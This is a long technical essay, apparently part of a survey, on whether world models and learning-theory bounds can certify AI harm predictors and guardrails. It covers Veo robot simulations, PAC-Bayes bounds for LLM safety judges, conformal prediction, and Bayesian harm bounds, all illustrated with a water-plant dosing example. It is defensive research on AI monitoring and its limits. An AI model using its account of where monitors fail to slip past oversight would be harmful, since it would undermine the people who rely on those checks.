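Neither result is close to what a safety test would need. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 22 metres in 1.6 seconds, so Vista's forecasts go wrong before many manoeuvres are over. Both models reached L1 and only part of L2, because the researchers measured how long the forecasts followed the commanded path but did not check them against real physics or build a way to refuse unfamiliar inputs. They also say it is still open whether the levels are in the right order and are enough together.

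To reach L1, the plant's network must produce forecasts that change sensibly with the dose. For it to reach L4, the operators need real outcomes of doses that the network has assessed.

### Comparing forecasts with real trials

Google DeepMind has published one of the larger comparisons between a video world model and reality. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted the company's video generator, Veo, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show as the robot carried out a sequence of movements. They ran eight versions of the robot's controller in the model for eight seconds at a time, and people judged from the video whether each attempt succeeded. They also ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

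The model accurately ranked the eight controllers across 80 combinations of scene and instruction in familiar settings. The researchers then changed the scenes with an image editor and made the same changes in the real world. They laid a coloured cloth on the table, added a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or asked the robot to handle an object absent from its training data. For the best controller, the model correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least and the new object most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, but this figure is based on only a few conditions.

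The model's predicted success rates were too low throughout. This matters little when comparing two controllers, but a guardrail that blocks actions above a set probability of harm depends on the absolute figures. A model that underestimates success may also underestimate harm, because a robot that fails to pick up a knife in the video can't go on to drop it on someone.

The team also used the model to search for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, a robot instructed to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. When the researchers set up these scenes with real props, the robot behaved as predicted. This is good evidence that some of the model's predictions of danger are correct. To estimate how often the model fails to predict danger, the researchers would also need real trials of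 scenes in which it had predicted safe behaviour.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) ran the same sequence of actions in Crafter, a survival game, and in a learned model of it. Lava appeared in the game from the second step onward but never in the model's version. A harm detector given only the model's version could not have detected the lava. Veo sometimes makes the opposite mistake, generating an object from nowhere while the robot is handling something else.

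Forecast length is another limit. Choromanski and colleagues describe consistent forecasts of a minute or more as a future goal. Errors can accumulate when a model predicts each moment from its own previous prediction. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a search for good actions can then favour those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An eight-second forecast may be long enough to test a grasp, but a dosing change can take hours to do harm. The plant's network avoids this chain of predictions by forecasting the 24-hour outcome directly, but this leaves the operators no intermediate steps to check.

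### What a restricted structure can certify

If engineers restrict how a model can work, they can sometimes prove a statement about conditions that nobody has tried. What they can prove depends on the restriction.

Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, uses symmetry. Suppose a robot pushes a block across a uniform table. If someone turns the robot, the block and the direction of the push by 90 degrees, the result also turns by 90 degrees. A network is equivariant if its forecasts turn in the same way, and engineers can build this property into its design. Wang proves that, for such a network,

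error(turned start, turned actions) = error(start, actions)

for any number of steps. The proof is short. Turning the start and the actions turns the forecast, and it turns the real outcome by the same amount. The distance between two points doesn't change when both turn together, so the error stays the same. It also holds for any combination of symmetries once engineers have checked each basic one. With six symmetries that can each be on or off, six checks cover all 64 combinations.

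In simulated pushing tasks, Wang compared an equivariant model with an ordinary one seven times as large. The large model was competitive in the orientations it had trained on, but its error grew by orders of magnitude in others. The equivariant model's error was the same in every orientation.

The certificate doesn't limit the size of the error. If the forecast is off by five centimetres when the robot faces north, it will be off by five centimetres when it faces east. The certificate also assumes that the real system has the symmetry, which can't be established by examining the network. If the network's symmetry is only approximate, the difference between the two errors can grow with time, and in a chaotic system it grows exponentially. If the difference doubles every day, making it a thousand times smaller at the start delays it from reaching a given size by only about ten days. Wang describes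 the work as a small-scale proof of principle.

At the water plant, two identical tanks would provide a symmetry, because swapping them should swap their forecasts. But no symmetry relates warm water to cold water, because reactions run at different speeds in each, so the certificate would not help with a cold flood after a warm summer.

Researchers at the University of Florida restrict a world model in a different way, to verify controllers that steer by camera. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write such a system as

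next state = f(state, C(P(state)))

The camera P turns the state of the system into an image, the controller C turns the image into an action, and the known dynamics f produce the next state. There is no equation for the camera, so a trained network generates the image from the physical state. Earlier networks of this kind also took random numbers as input to vary their images. A verifier had to allow for every value those numbers could take, which made its conclusions too loose to be useful. The Florida network has no random input, so it produces one image for each state.

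The verifier starts with a range of initial states and calculates bounds on where the system could be at each later step. It certifies the range as safe if every path within the bounds is safe, and as unsafe if every path violates the safety rule. Otherwise, it returns "unknown". On four simulated tasks, the bounds on how safely the system behaved were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a network that used random inputs. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a better way of dividing the initial states cut the unknown share from 21.88 to 8.18 percent. The remaining 92 percent includes states that the verifier certified as unsafe.

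This certificate covers every initial state in the stated range for a stated number of steps, which no amount of sampling could do. But it applies to a system in which the learned network has replaced the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) objects that a model with one image per state leaves out the environmental variation that makes the problem hard. A real camera might show the same road in fog, in glare or through a dirty lens. *New preprint*, an announcement from the University of Florida laboratory, claims that the group transferred guarantees from such models to the real image-based system. Any such transfer needs a limit on how much error the generated images can cause in the controller, and the evidence for that limit has to come from real images.

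Engineers faced a version of this problem long before the current interest in world models. A full simulation of air flowing through a building can take hours or days, but a control system must respond in seconds or minutes. Engineers therefore built reduced-order models, which describe the system by a few dominant patterns and predict how the strength of each will change. In *Reduced-Order Models*, Ghosh (2026) argues that these were effectively world models and that, unlike most learned ones, they had a mathematical bound on a prediction's error that engineers could calculate before acting on it. His main example is a data centre where a reduced-order model used readings from about 100 temperature sensors to predict the effect of changes in the air conditioning.

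Unlike Wang's certificate, these bounds limit the size of the error. But Ghosh acknowledges that they held for only seconds ahead and depended on constants that engineers had to calibrate at each installation. A bound derived for one plant would therefore be of little use at another. The patterns can also change when someone acts on the system. In studies of turbulence, patterns learned from a flow became distorted under the controls whose effect the model was supposed to predict. The people who calculate a bound must still ask whether the model leaves out a process that matters, such as a reaction with organic matter.

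Ghosh proposes a test for any model that helps to control a dangerous system. For every action, the model must either predict the consequence within a certified tolerance or report that it can't. He would accept a model that works in a narrow range and reliably refuses outside it, and reject a more accurate one that makes confident predictions everywhere. This seems right for the plant, but someone should also count the refusals, because a model that refuses every difficult case would pass the test without being useful.

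### A test plan for the water plant

The engineers can begin by testing the network on plants that were not in its training data. Suppose they have logs from 30 similar plants. If they split the data at random, every plant will appear in both the training set and the test set, and the network can score well by learning each plant's peculiarities. They should instead train on 29 plants, test on the one left out, and repeat this for every plant. If the method fails at none of the 30, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate at similar plants below about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Each round produces a different network, so this procedure tests the training method, and the final network still needs its own trial at a new plant.

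The engineers should next test dosing changes outside the training data. They can first remove every dose above a certain level from the log, retrain the network and see how well it predicts the effects of those doses. They can then try new doses in a side stream. Some should be doses where the network and a chemical model disagree most, because those trials are the most likely to expose a wrong rule. The engineers should choose others at random from the range they intend to allow, because they can't estimate the miss rate from trials picked for disagreement.

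Many physical checks need no new water samples, so a computer can run millions of them. If the river contains no contaminant and the water contains no dosing chemical that could form one, the predicted probability of a breach should be close to zero. It should be close to one for an overdose that chemists know would cause a breach. The plant's overall predicted risk should stay the same if the records of two identical tanks are swapped, or if a different history leaves the water in exactly the same condition. The engineers need both kinds of check, because a network that gives every change a 1 percent risk would pass every test that the risk stays the same but fail the overdose test. Failing any check proves that something is wrong, but passing one rules out only that particular error.

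Finally, the engineers can simulate sensor faults. Using past changes with laboratory-confirmed outcomes, they can freeze one sensor's reading, lower it by 30 percent, delay it by six hours or delete it, then do the same to two sensors at once. They should look especially for breaches that the network predicted from the correct readings but missed with the altered ones. If a fault hides a breach that no remaining instrument could reveal, the network can't be expected to predict it, and the plant needs another instrument or a rule that stops dosing changes until someone repairs the sensor.

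The engineers should set the pass marks before testing and record the temperatures, doses, suppliers and sensor conditions under which the network passed. A proposal outside those ranges should go to a chemist, however low the risk the network assigns to it.

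## What learning theory can guarantee

Skalse thought that people might have more reason to trust a black-box harm predictor if it came with a learning-theoretic guarantee. His example was a network trained to model the rules of chess. Engineers could use ordinary statistics to bound the share of positions and moves the network gets wrong, without knowing how it works. Many such theorems now exist. They differ in what they assume about the data and in what they average over, and both differences matter to someone deciding about a single dose on a particular day.

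### A bound from held-out tests

The simplest theorem covers a network that engineers test on cases it has never seen. It rests on an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If the n test cases are i.i.d. and played no part in building the network, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √( ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n )

With 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.0 ÷ 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. If the water plant's network is wrong on 2 percent of the tests, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is at most 3.2 percent.

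For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases, this margin is far too wide. A network that always answers "safe" has an error rate of 0.01 percent, and the margin is about 120 times that. Reducing the margin to 0.01 percentage points would take about 150 million tests, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of n. The 3/n rule gives a much tighter bound when the network makes no errors, but a network that always answers "safe" still has a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 tests without an error.

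The theorem also requires the engineers to choose the network before testing it. If they train 1,000 networks and keep the one with the best test score, that score is partly luck. They can correct for this by dividing δ by 1,000, so the bound holds for all the networks at once. The margin then rises only from 1.2 to 2.2 points.

### Bounds that use the training data

Training also selects one network from many, but from a vastly larger set. Theorists have extended the same correction to cover training. The resulting PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds let engineers use the same data to train a network and to bound its error.

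The engineers first give every network h that training could produce a share P(h) of the total allowance for bad luck. They must do this before seeing the data, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a version that, for error rates, becomes

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2m )

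where m is the number of training cases. If one network gets the whole allowance, P(h) = 1 and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's bound. If 1,000 networks get equal shares, it gives the margin of 2.2 points.

A common choice of P gives larger shares to networks with shorter descriptions. A network that takes b bits to describe gets a share of roughly 2^(−b), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69b. PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this to a learner that produces a probability distribution over networks, with a penalty that depends on how far that distribution has moved from P. These bounds hold whether or not anyone believes that P describes the world, but a badly chosen P makes them loose.

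Suppose the plant has 10,000 labelled changes and a network with a million weights, each stored in 4 bits. Describing the network takes 4 million bits, so the margin is about 1,200 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) calls such a bound vacuous, meaning that the limit it puts on the error is too high to be informative, as any limit above 100 percent is. To bring the margin down to 5 points, the engineers would need a network they could describe in 68 bits, about as much as eight letters of text.

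Many large networks are flexible enough to fit training data with random labels. Such a network has zero training error but does no better than chance on new cases, so a bound that treats all networks of the same size alike has to allow for that outcome. A useful bound must depend on a property of the particular network that training found. The main candidate is that the network can be described briefly.

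### Bounds for language models since 2023

In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. They trained a version of GPT-2, a small early language model, in a way that kept its description very short. They proved that it would wrongly predict the next token (a word or part of a word) at most 96.41 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for random guessing. This training method made the model much worse at predicting text than the ordinary GPT-2, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound for the ordinary GPT-2 was vacuous.

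That work treated each document as one data point. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted each token instead, which gave 1.2 trillion data points in one dataset. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the paper replaced the i.i.d. assumption with a theorem about martingales, sequences in which each new deviation averages zero given everything before it. For publicly available models compressed to 2 bits per weight, this produced much lower limits on the error.

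| Year | Model | What counts as an error | Proven limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2, specially compressed | wrong next token | 96.41% |
| 2024 | LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | wrong next token | 47.50% |
| 2024 | LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | wrong next token | 58.26% |
| 2026 | five safety judges, specially adapted | wrong verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" | 16.9% to 22.6% |

The 2024 bounds cover less than the 2023 bound. They apply to new draws of the next token in contexts the data already contain, not to new contexts. A similar bound for the plant would limit the network's average error if the same past days happened again with different random outcomes. It wouldn't cover next week, which is what the operators want to know about.

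*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the model's loss varies. In its example of a typical model, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the bound adds at most 1.8, for a total of at most 3.8. A loss of 2 nats is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats that of choosing among 45, compared with 50,000 for random guessing.

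The newest of these bounds comes from a shorter way of describing a model. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) train a "student" model on text that the student itself generates, while a "teacher" model selects which samples to keep. Anyone with a record of those selections can rebuild the student, and the record is short because it needs many bits only where the two models' predictions differ. For models trained with the usual balance of size and data, the record takes about 1 bit per weight. The resulting bound is tighter than one for a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, even if that compression did not degrade the model, and it tightens further as models grow. But the bound applies only to the student, so an operator who wants the guarantee must use the student instead of the original model.

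All these bounds concern the prediction of text. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) comes much closer to harm prediction. It gives bounds for judges, which are language models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. The researchers froze each judge and trained only a small add-on, called an adaptor, to fit it to a new dataset. Only the adaptor counts towards the description, because the judge was fixed in advance. Standard adaptors took 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and their bounds were vacuous even with about 300,000 labelled examples. The most compact design, which can take as few as 80 bits, gave the limits in the last row of the table. Its error rate on test data was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than a standard adaptor's.

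The bound holds only if the frozen judge is independent of the examples used to certify the adaptor. Anyone who uses a public benchmark should therefore check that the judge wasn't trained on it. Lamb and colleagues also say that the guarantee no longer applies if the monitored model, its instructions or the questions people ask change. At the plant, it would no longer apply after a change of supplier or dosing software.

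A limit of 17 percent on all errors would be useless at the plant anyway, because a network that always answers "safe" is wrong about only 1 percent of changes there. The engineers could bound the miss rate by applying the theorem to harmful changes alone, but m would then count only those changes. They would usually do better to hold back some data for testing. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks remain much weaker than estimates from a separate test set. These bounds are mainly useful when labelled cases are so scarce that the engineers can't spare any from training.

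### Conformal prediction

A held-out test measures the error rate of a fixed rule. With conformal prediction, developed largely by the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues, users instead choose the error rate they can tolerate, and the method finds a rule that meets it.

Suppose the engineers want the plant's network to miss at most 5 percent of harmful changes. They collect 99 changes that caused a breach and that were not in the network's training data. The fifth-lowest of the network's forecasts for these changes is 8 percent, so they block every future change with a forecast of 8 percent or more.

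To prove this, we add the next harmful change to the list, which makes 100. If nothing distinguishes the new change from the old ones except the order in which they happened, its forecast is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The network misses the change only if that forecast is below the fifth-lowest of the old forecasts, which requires a rank from 1 to 5. The probability of that is 5 in 100.

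This argument holds for any network, even a useless one that forecasts 1 percent for every change. The threshold would then be 1 percent, so the operators would block every change, including all the harmful ones. The guarantee does not cover the false alarm rate, which is where a bad network's faults will show up, so the engineers have to measure that rate separately.

Conformal prediction doesn't much reduce the number of harmful changes needed. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 of them, because a new harmful change must have at most one chance in 1,000 of ranking below all of them. The 5 percent miss rate guaranteed with 99 harmful changes is an average over the different sets of 99 the engineers could have collected. About one such set in 20 will produce a threshold with a true miss rate of 9 percent or more.

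The guarantee also applies only to the average over cases. Suppose 10 percent of harmful changes happen during floods, and the network misses half of those but catches all the others. Its overall miss rate is 5 percent, which meets the guarantee, but an operator who consults it during a flood has a 50 percent chance of missing a breach.

The engineers can calibrate separately for floods if they have at least 19 harmful flood cases. They can't calibrate separately for each individual case, because no two days at the plant are exactly alike. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021), Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed that this limit applies to any method that makes no further assumptions about the data. If such a method guarantees its success rate for every individual case, or even for every sizeable group, it can't do much better than give answers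 too wide to be useful.

### Guarantees for a stated list of groups

Between the overall average and the single case there is a compromise. People can list the groups they care about and require the forecasts to be calibrated within each one. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this condition in *Multicalibration* (2018). For every group g on the list and every forecast value v, it requires

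| average of H among cases in g with forecast v − v | ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. Implementations usually ignore groups that are too small to measure.

Suppose the plant's network forecast a 10 percent chance of a breach for each of 1,000 changes, and 100 of them caused one. The forecasts are calibrated overall. But 200 of the changes happened in muddy water and caused 60 breaches, a rate of 30 percent, while the other 800 happened in clear water and caused 40, a rate of 5 percent. If "muddy" and "clear" are on the list, the training procedure finds both gaps and corrects the forecasts to match these rates.

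Correcting one group can introduce errors in another that overlaps it, but the procedure still finishes because each correction improves the Brier score. The correction for muddy water changes the forecast by 0.2 for a fifth of these cases, which lowers the score by 0.2 × 0.2², or 0.008. The score is always between 0 and 1, so if the procedure makes only corrections that lower it by at least 0.001, it will stop after at most 1,000 of them.

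*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the same idea as a contest. For each change, a computer invents an outcome by tossing a coin weighted by the network's forecast. A test then receives either the real outcomes or the invented ones and tries to tell which it has. The forecasts pass if, for every test A on a stated list,

| Pr[A accepts real outcomes] − Pr[A accepts invented outcomes] | ≤ ε

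If the tests can see the forecasts, this condition is essentially multicalibration. Stronger versions let the tests examine the network's code.

Both guarantees cover only the groups on the list. The plant measures organic matter one day a week, so it can't list "high organic matter" as a group for the other six days, and the forecasts may be badly wrong when organic matter is high on those days. The list can be long, because the number of cases needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but each group needs enough cases of its own. If a breach has never happened in a group, the plant can't tell from that group's cases whether a forecast of 0.01 percent should have been 1 percent. And if the sensor reads low, the invented outcomes will match its readings rather than the true levels.

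### When conditions change

Calibration within groups gives some protection against distribution shift. Forecasts that were calibrated separately for floods and for dry weather stay calibrated when floods become more common, as long as conditions within each group behave as they did before. Changes within the groups are harder to handle.

One family of theorems limits how much worse a model can get by how far the new conditions are from the old. The simplest version uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

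error rate in use ≤ error rate in testing + total variation distance

An error is an event, so its probability can differ between testing and use by at most the distance between the two distributions. If floods made up 0.1 percent of the test cases and will make up 5 percent of the cases in use, and nothing else changes, the distance is 4.9 points. A network with a proven error rate of 1.2 percent in testing will then err on at most 6.1 percent of cases in use. But if new software proposes only doses that no operator ever tried, the distance is 100 points and the bound guarantees nothing.

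Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a finer bound in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It counts only the differences between old and new conditions that the class of models could detect, which engineers can estimate from new cases without knowing their outcomes. But it adds a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single model in the class can achieve on old and new conditions. If no model in the class can represent how the plant's chemistry changes in cold water, λ is large. The engineers can't measure λ without outcomes from cold water, which they don't have.

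No method can avoid this problem entirely. Two rules fitted all the plant's measurements but disagreed about whether a dose of 6 milligrams would exceed the legal limit. If one plant followed the first rule and another followed the second, their logs could be identical. Any learner would then make the same forecast for both plants and be wrong about one of them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David and colleagues proved more general results of this kind. They showed that even if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, neither similar inputs nor the existence of a model that does well in both the training and the new conditions is enough for success on its own.

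A learner can still decline to answer. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues describe a learner that receives labelled cases from the old conditions and unlabelled cases from the new ones. It looks for rules that agree with its own on the old data but disagree on some of the new cases, and it abstains on the cases where they disagree. At a dose of 2.5 milligrams, the plant's two rules predict 25 and 25.3 micrograms, so the learner answers "safe". At a dose of 6, they disagree about whether the limit will be exceeded, so it abstains. The theorem guarantees that the learner makes few errors on the new cases it answers, however the new cases were chosen, and that it rarely abstains if conditions haven't changed. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) studies learners that instead test the new cases as a whole and either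 certify a low error rate on them or make no predictions.

This kind of guarantee fits harm prediction better than the others, because a plant can send the refused cases to a chemist. But the main theorem assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers. If the learner considers only straight lines, it will miss the second rule. If it considers every rule a large neural network could represent, it will find rules that disagree about almost any new case, so it will abstain almost everywhere. The known efficient algorithms mostly cover much simpler classes of rules.

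*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that designers should assume distribution shift will happen, since powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. It expresses the hope that a rigorous theory of how deep networks generalise might one day justify extrapolating from a limited set of tests to a wider range of conditions. None of the bounds described so far justifies this extrapolation without an assumption linking the tested conditions to the wider range.

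### Forecasts made one after another

Another branch of the theory does not assume that the data come from a fixed distribution. It considers a forecaster who makes a prediction each day and then learns the outcome. The guarantee bounds the forecaster's regret, which is the difference between the forecaster's total penalty and that of the best model on a list fixed in advance.

Suppose the plant has N candidate models and starts by giving each an equal weight. Every day it forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities, then multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened. Under the logarithmic score,

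total penalty ≤ total penalty of the best model + ln N

The mixture gives the whole record a probability equal to the average of the N models' probabilities. That average is at least 1/N of the best model's probability, and taking logarithms gives the bound. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary, and for black-box models as well as readable ones.

With 1,000 models, ln N is 6.9, which is a tiny excess over ten years of daily forecasts. However, 6.9 is also the penalty for a single breach to which the forecaster gave a probability of 0.1 percent. The forecaster could therefore make one confident, disastrous mistake, match the best model on every other day, and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also requires the outcome of every forecast, and the plant doesn't get outcomes for the doses it blocks.

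Two further gaps in this theory are central to the work of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme aims to base AI safety on learning theory. Ordinary regret bounds for agents that take actions are suited to settings where the learner can recover from its mistakes. Kosoy calls an irreversible mistake a trap, and no learner can find out by trial and error which actions are traps without risking them. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), she proved a regret bound for a learner that can hand some decisions to an advisor, provided the advisor avoids traps and has some chance of choosing the best action. It is unclear who could be that advisor for a harm that nobody has seen.

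The other gap is that the list of models may not contain the truth. If every model on the plant's list leaves out organic matter, a learner that stays close to the best of them can still predict badly. The learner can't fix this by making the list longer, because the real world includes the learner itself and is always more complicated than any model it can run. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which starts from hypotheses that describe only part of the world. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything that could happen. In their theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the learner prepares for the worst one in the set.

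For example, a chemist may know that organic matter in the river stays between 2 and 8 milligrams per litre, but not how often it takes each value. If a dose has a 0.1 percent risk of a breach at the low end and a 4 percent risk at the high end, the learner bases its decision on the 4 percent risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests treating people similarly, because their behaviour may be too complex for a model of it to be both accurate and readable. The world model would list the ways a person might behave, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier would check whether the safety specification holds for each.

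These theorists want to guarantee that if one of the partial descriptions is true, the learner will eventually do about as well as that description alone could ensure. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved regret bounds of this type for simple repeated choices. For harm prediction, assuming that one of the partial descriptions is true is more realistic than assuming that the true world is on the list. But the theorems are about idealised learners, and their bounds don't carry over to a neural network trained in the usual way. A description broad enough that we can be confident it is true may also lead the learner to block almost everything.

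### Errors that add up over many steps

Some world models predict far ahead by forecasting one step at a time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple formula for what this does to a proof of safety. Suppose a verifier has proved that an AI system meets its specification for n steps according to the world model, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

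(1 − ε)^n

Suppose a model of the plant forecasts one hour at a time, with a probability ε = 0.001 of error at each step. The probability of a forecast with no errors is 0.999^24, or 0.976, over 24 steps and 0.37 over 1,000 steps, about six weeks.

Even the first figure leaves a 2.4 percent chance that the model goes wrong within a day. Only 1 percent of dosing changes cause a breach, so the operators could get a better assurance by assuming that every change is safe. For a 99 percent chance of no error over 1,000 steps, the model would have to err at most once in 100,000 steps. By the 3/n rule, the engineers would need about 300,000 independent steps without an error to show that.

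The formula also holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given that all the earlier steps were right. If the engineers know only the average error rate at each step, they can conclude only that the probability of getting all n steps right is at least 1 − nε. This lower bound is 0.976 for 24 steps but zero for 1,000. The error rate must also hold for the actions the system will choose, including any selected by a search.

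In other ways the formula is too pessimistic. It counts any error as a failure, although an error of one microgram rarely turns a safe day into a breach. It also doesn't apply to a direct 24-hour forecast like the one the plant's network makes. For models that predict step by step, Skalse suggested comparing the predictions with events as they happen and switching to a safe mode at the first contradiction. At the plant, the operators could stop dosing as soon as an hourly reading departed from the forecast. This helps when the harm develops slowly enough for someone to stop it.

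### Averages and particular forecasts

None of the bounds on a network's error require understanding the network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 2026 paper that applies PAC-Bayes to the later stages of a language model's training, notes that the theorem puts no constraint on how the model was chosen. Conformal prediction doesn't even require the model to be accurate. In that sense, Skalse was right that a black box can come with a guarantee.

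The theorems require facts about the plant instead of facts about the network: that next year's changes will resemble last year's, that the labels are right, that the list of groups includes the important ones, or that the true rule is among those the learner considers. Neither the theorems nor the network's test score can establish these facts, but a chemist who knows the river may be able to defend some of them.

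The bounds on error also do not justify trusting a particular forecast. A held-out test or a PAC-Bayes bound averages over all cases, multicalibration averages over the cases in a group, and a regret bound adds up penalties over time. When the network forecasts a 0.1 percent risk for tonight's dose, the operators learn at most that its forecasts are usually about right across the cases the guarantee covers.

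A guarantee for a single case requires an assumption that holds for every case. Suppose a chemist can show from known reactions that, in otherwise identical conditions, each extra milligram of the dosing chemical adds at most 15 micrograms of contaminant. The plant measured 40 micrograms at a dose of 4 milligrams, so a dose of 6 can produce at most 70, which is below the limit of 80. This excludes the rule that predicted 120. The guarantee applies to that dose on that day and doesn't require averaging or past breaches, but it doesn't use the network either. If the chemist could prove only a maximum of 25 micrograms per milligram, the contaminant could reach 90, and the operators would again have to rely on the network's forecast and its average record.

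## Bayesian bounds on harm and the Scientist AI predictor

The chemist's guarantee about one dose relied on a known limit to how fast the contaminant can rise. A weaker assumption is that one theory on a list is true, even if nobody knows which. Each theory gives a probability that tonight's dose will cause a breach, and the highest of these is at least as high as the true theory's.

Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. If the committee decides by majority vote, it may outvote the correct member and approve a harmful action. If it always adopts its most pessimistic member's forecast, it can't underestimate the risk. But a large enough committee will include someone whose theory predicts disaster from any action, so it has to exclude theories that the data have made implausible. It can identify them by their low posterior probability,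 which is proportional to the theory's prior (its probability before the data) multiplied by the probability it gave to the data.

### Two bounds

Bengio and colleagues prove two main bounds. In both, Z is the record so far, x is the present situation together with the proposed action, and τ* is the true theory.

For Proposition 3.3, the learner looks for a "cautious" theory τ′, the one with the highest value of

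P(τ | Z) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, Z)

This is the theory's posterior multiplied by the probability of harm it gives. Once there is enough data,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, Z) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ′, Z)

The true probability of harm is no higher than the cautious theory's. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so the cautious theory's posterior is no larger. But the cautious theory's posterior multiplied by its probability of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory, so its probability of harm must be at least as large.

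The proposition assumes that the data are i.i.d., that the theories are distinct and countable, and that the true theory is among them with a prior above zero. It also doesn't specify how much data is needed, so the operators of the water plant would never know whether they had enough.

Proposition 4.5 needs neither i.i.d. data nor a waiting period. The learner ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Let K be the set of theories it keeps. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

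P(H = 1 | x, τ*, Z) ≤ the highest P(H = 1 | x, τ, Z) of any theory τ in K

at every time and for every action. So the true probability of harm is no higher than that of the most pessimistic theory the learner has kept.

The proof treats 1 divided by the true theory's posterior like the price of a stock. If the true theory generates the data, nobody can expect to profit by holding this stock. The chance that its price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ, since otherwise buying the stock and selling it at that price would have an expected profit. So the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the learner always keeps the true theory.

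### A worked example

Suppose the plant's chemist has three theories of how the contaminant forms and gives each a prior of one third. After a few years of data, the theories' posteriors and forecasts for tonight's dose are as follows.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a breach | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dose matters | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Temperature matters too | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
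| Organic matter matters too | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The sum of the products, 0.0087, is the average probability of a breach. If the plant blocks doses with a risk above 5 percent, it would allow this one based on the average.

For 95 percent confidence under Proposition 4.5, α must be less than 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.0167, so the chemist can choose 0.015. The organic-matter theory's posterior of 0.01 is below 0.015, so the learner drops that theory and keeps the temperature theory, and the bound is 0.02. For 98 percent confidence, α must be less than about 0.0067. The chemist chooses 0.006, so the learner keeps the organic-matter theory too, and the bound rises to 0.6. The plant would therefore give the dose at 95 percent confidence but block it at 98 percent.

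The jump comes at 97 percent because, if the organic-matter theory were true, its posterior would have at most a 3 percent chance of ever falling from one third to 0.01. Someone can therefore ignore the organic-matter theory if they accept a 5 percent chance of wrongly dropping the true theory, but not if they accept only 2 percent.

Under Proposition 3.3, the organic-matter theory has the largest product, so it is the cautious theory and the bound is 0.6. If only the dose matters, the true risk is 0.001 and the bound is 600 times too high.

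A single experiment could change the decision. If the operators try the dose in a side stream and no breach follows, the posterior of the organic-matter theory falls to about 0.004, because under that theory the probability of no breach was only 0.4. The bound at 98 percent confidence then returns to 0.02.

### What the bounds assume about the list

With 1,000 equally probable theories instead of three, 95 percent confidence requires an α below 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of one in 20,000 could be enough to block a dose. If the prior halves with every extra bit in a theory's description, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior of around 2^(−100), and α must be smaller still. The operators also don't know which theory is true, so they have to set α for the least probable theory they want to guard against. The more theories they allow for, the more often the guardrail will block harmless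 doses.

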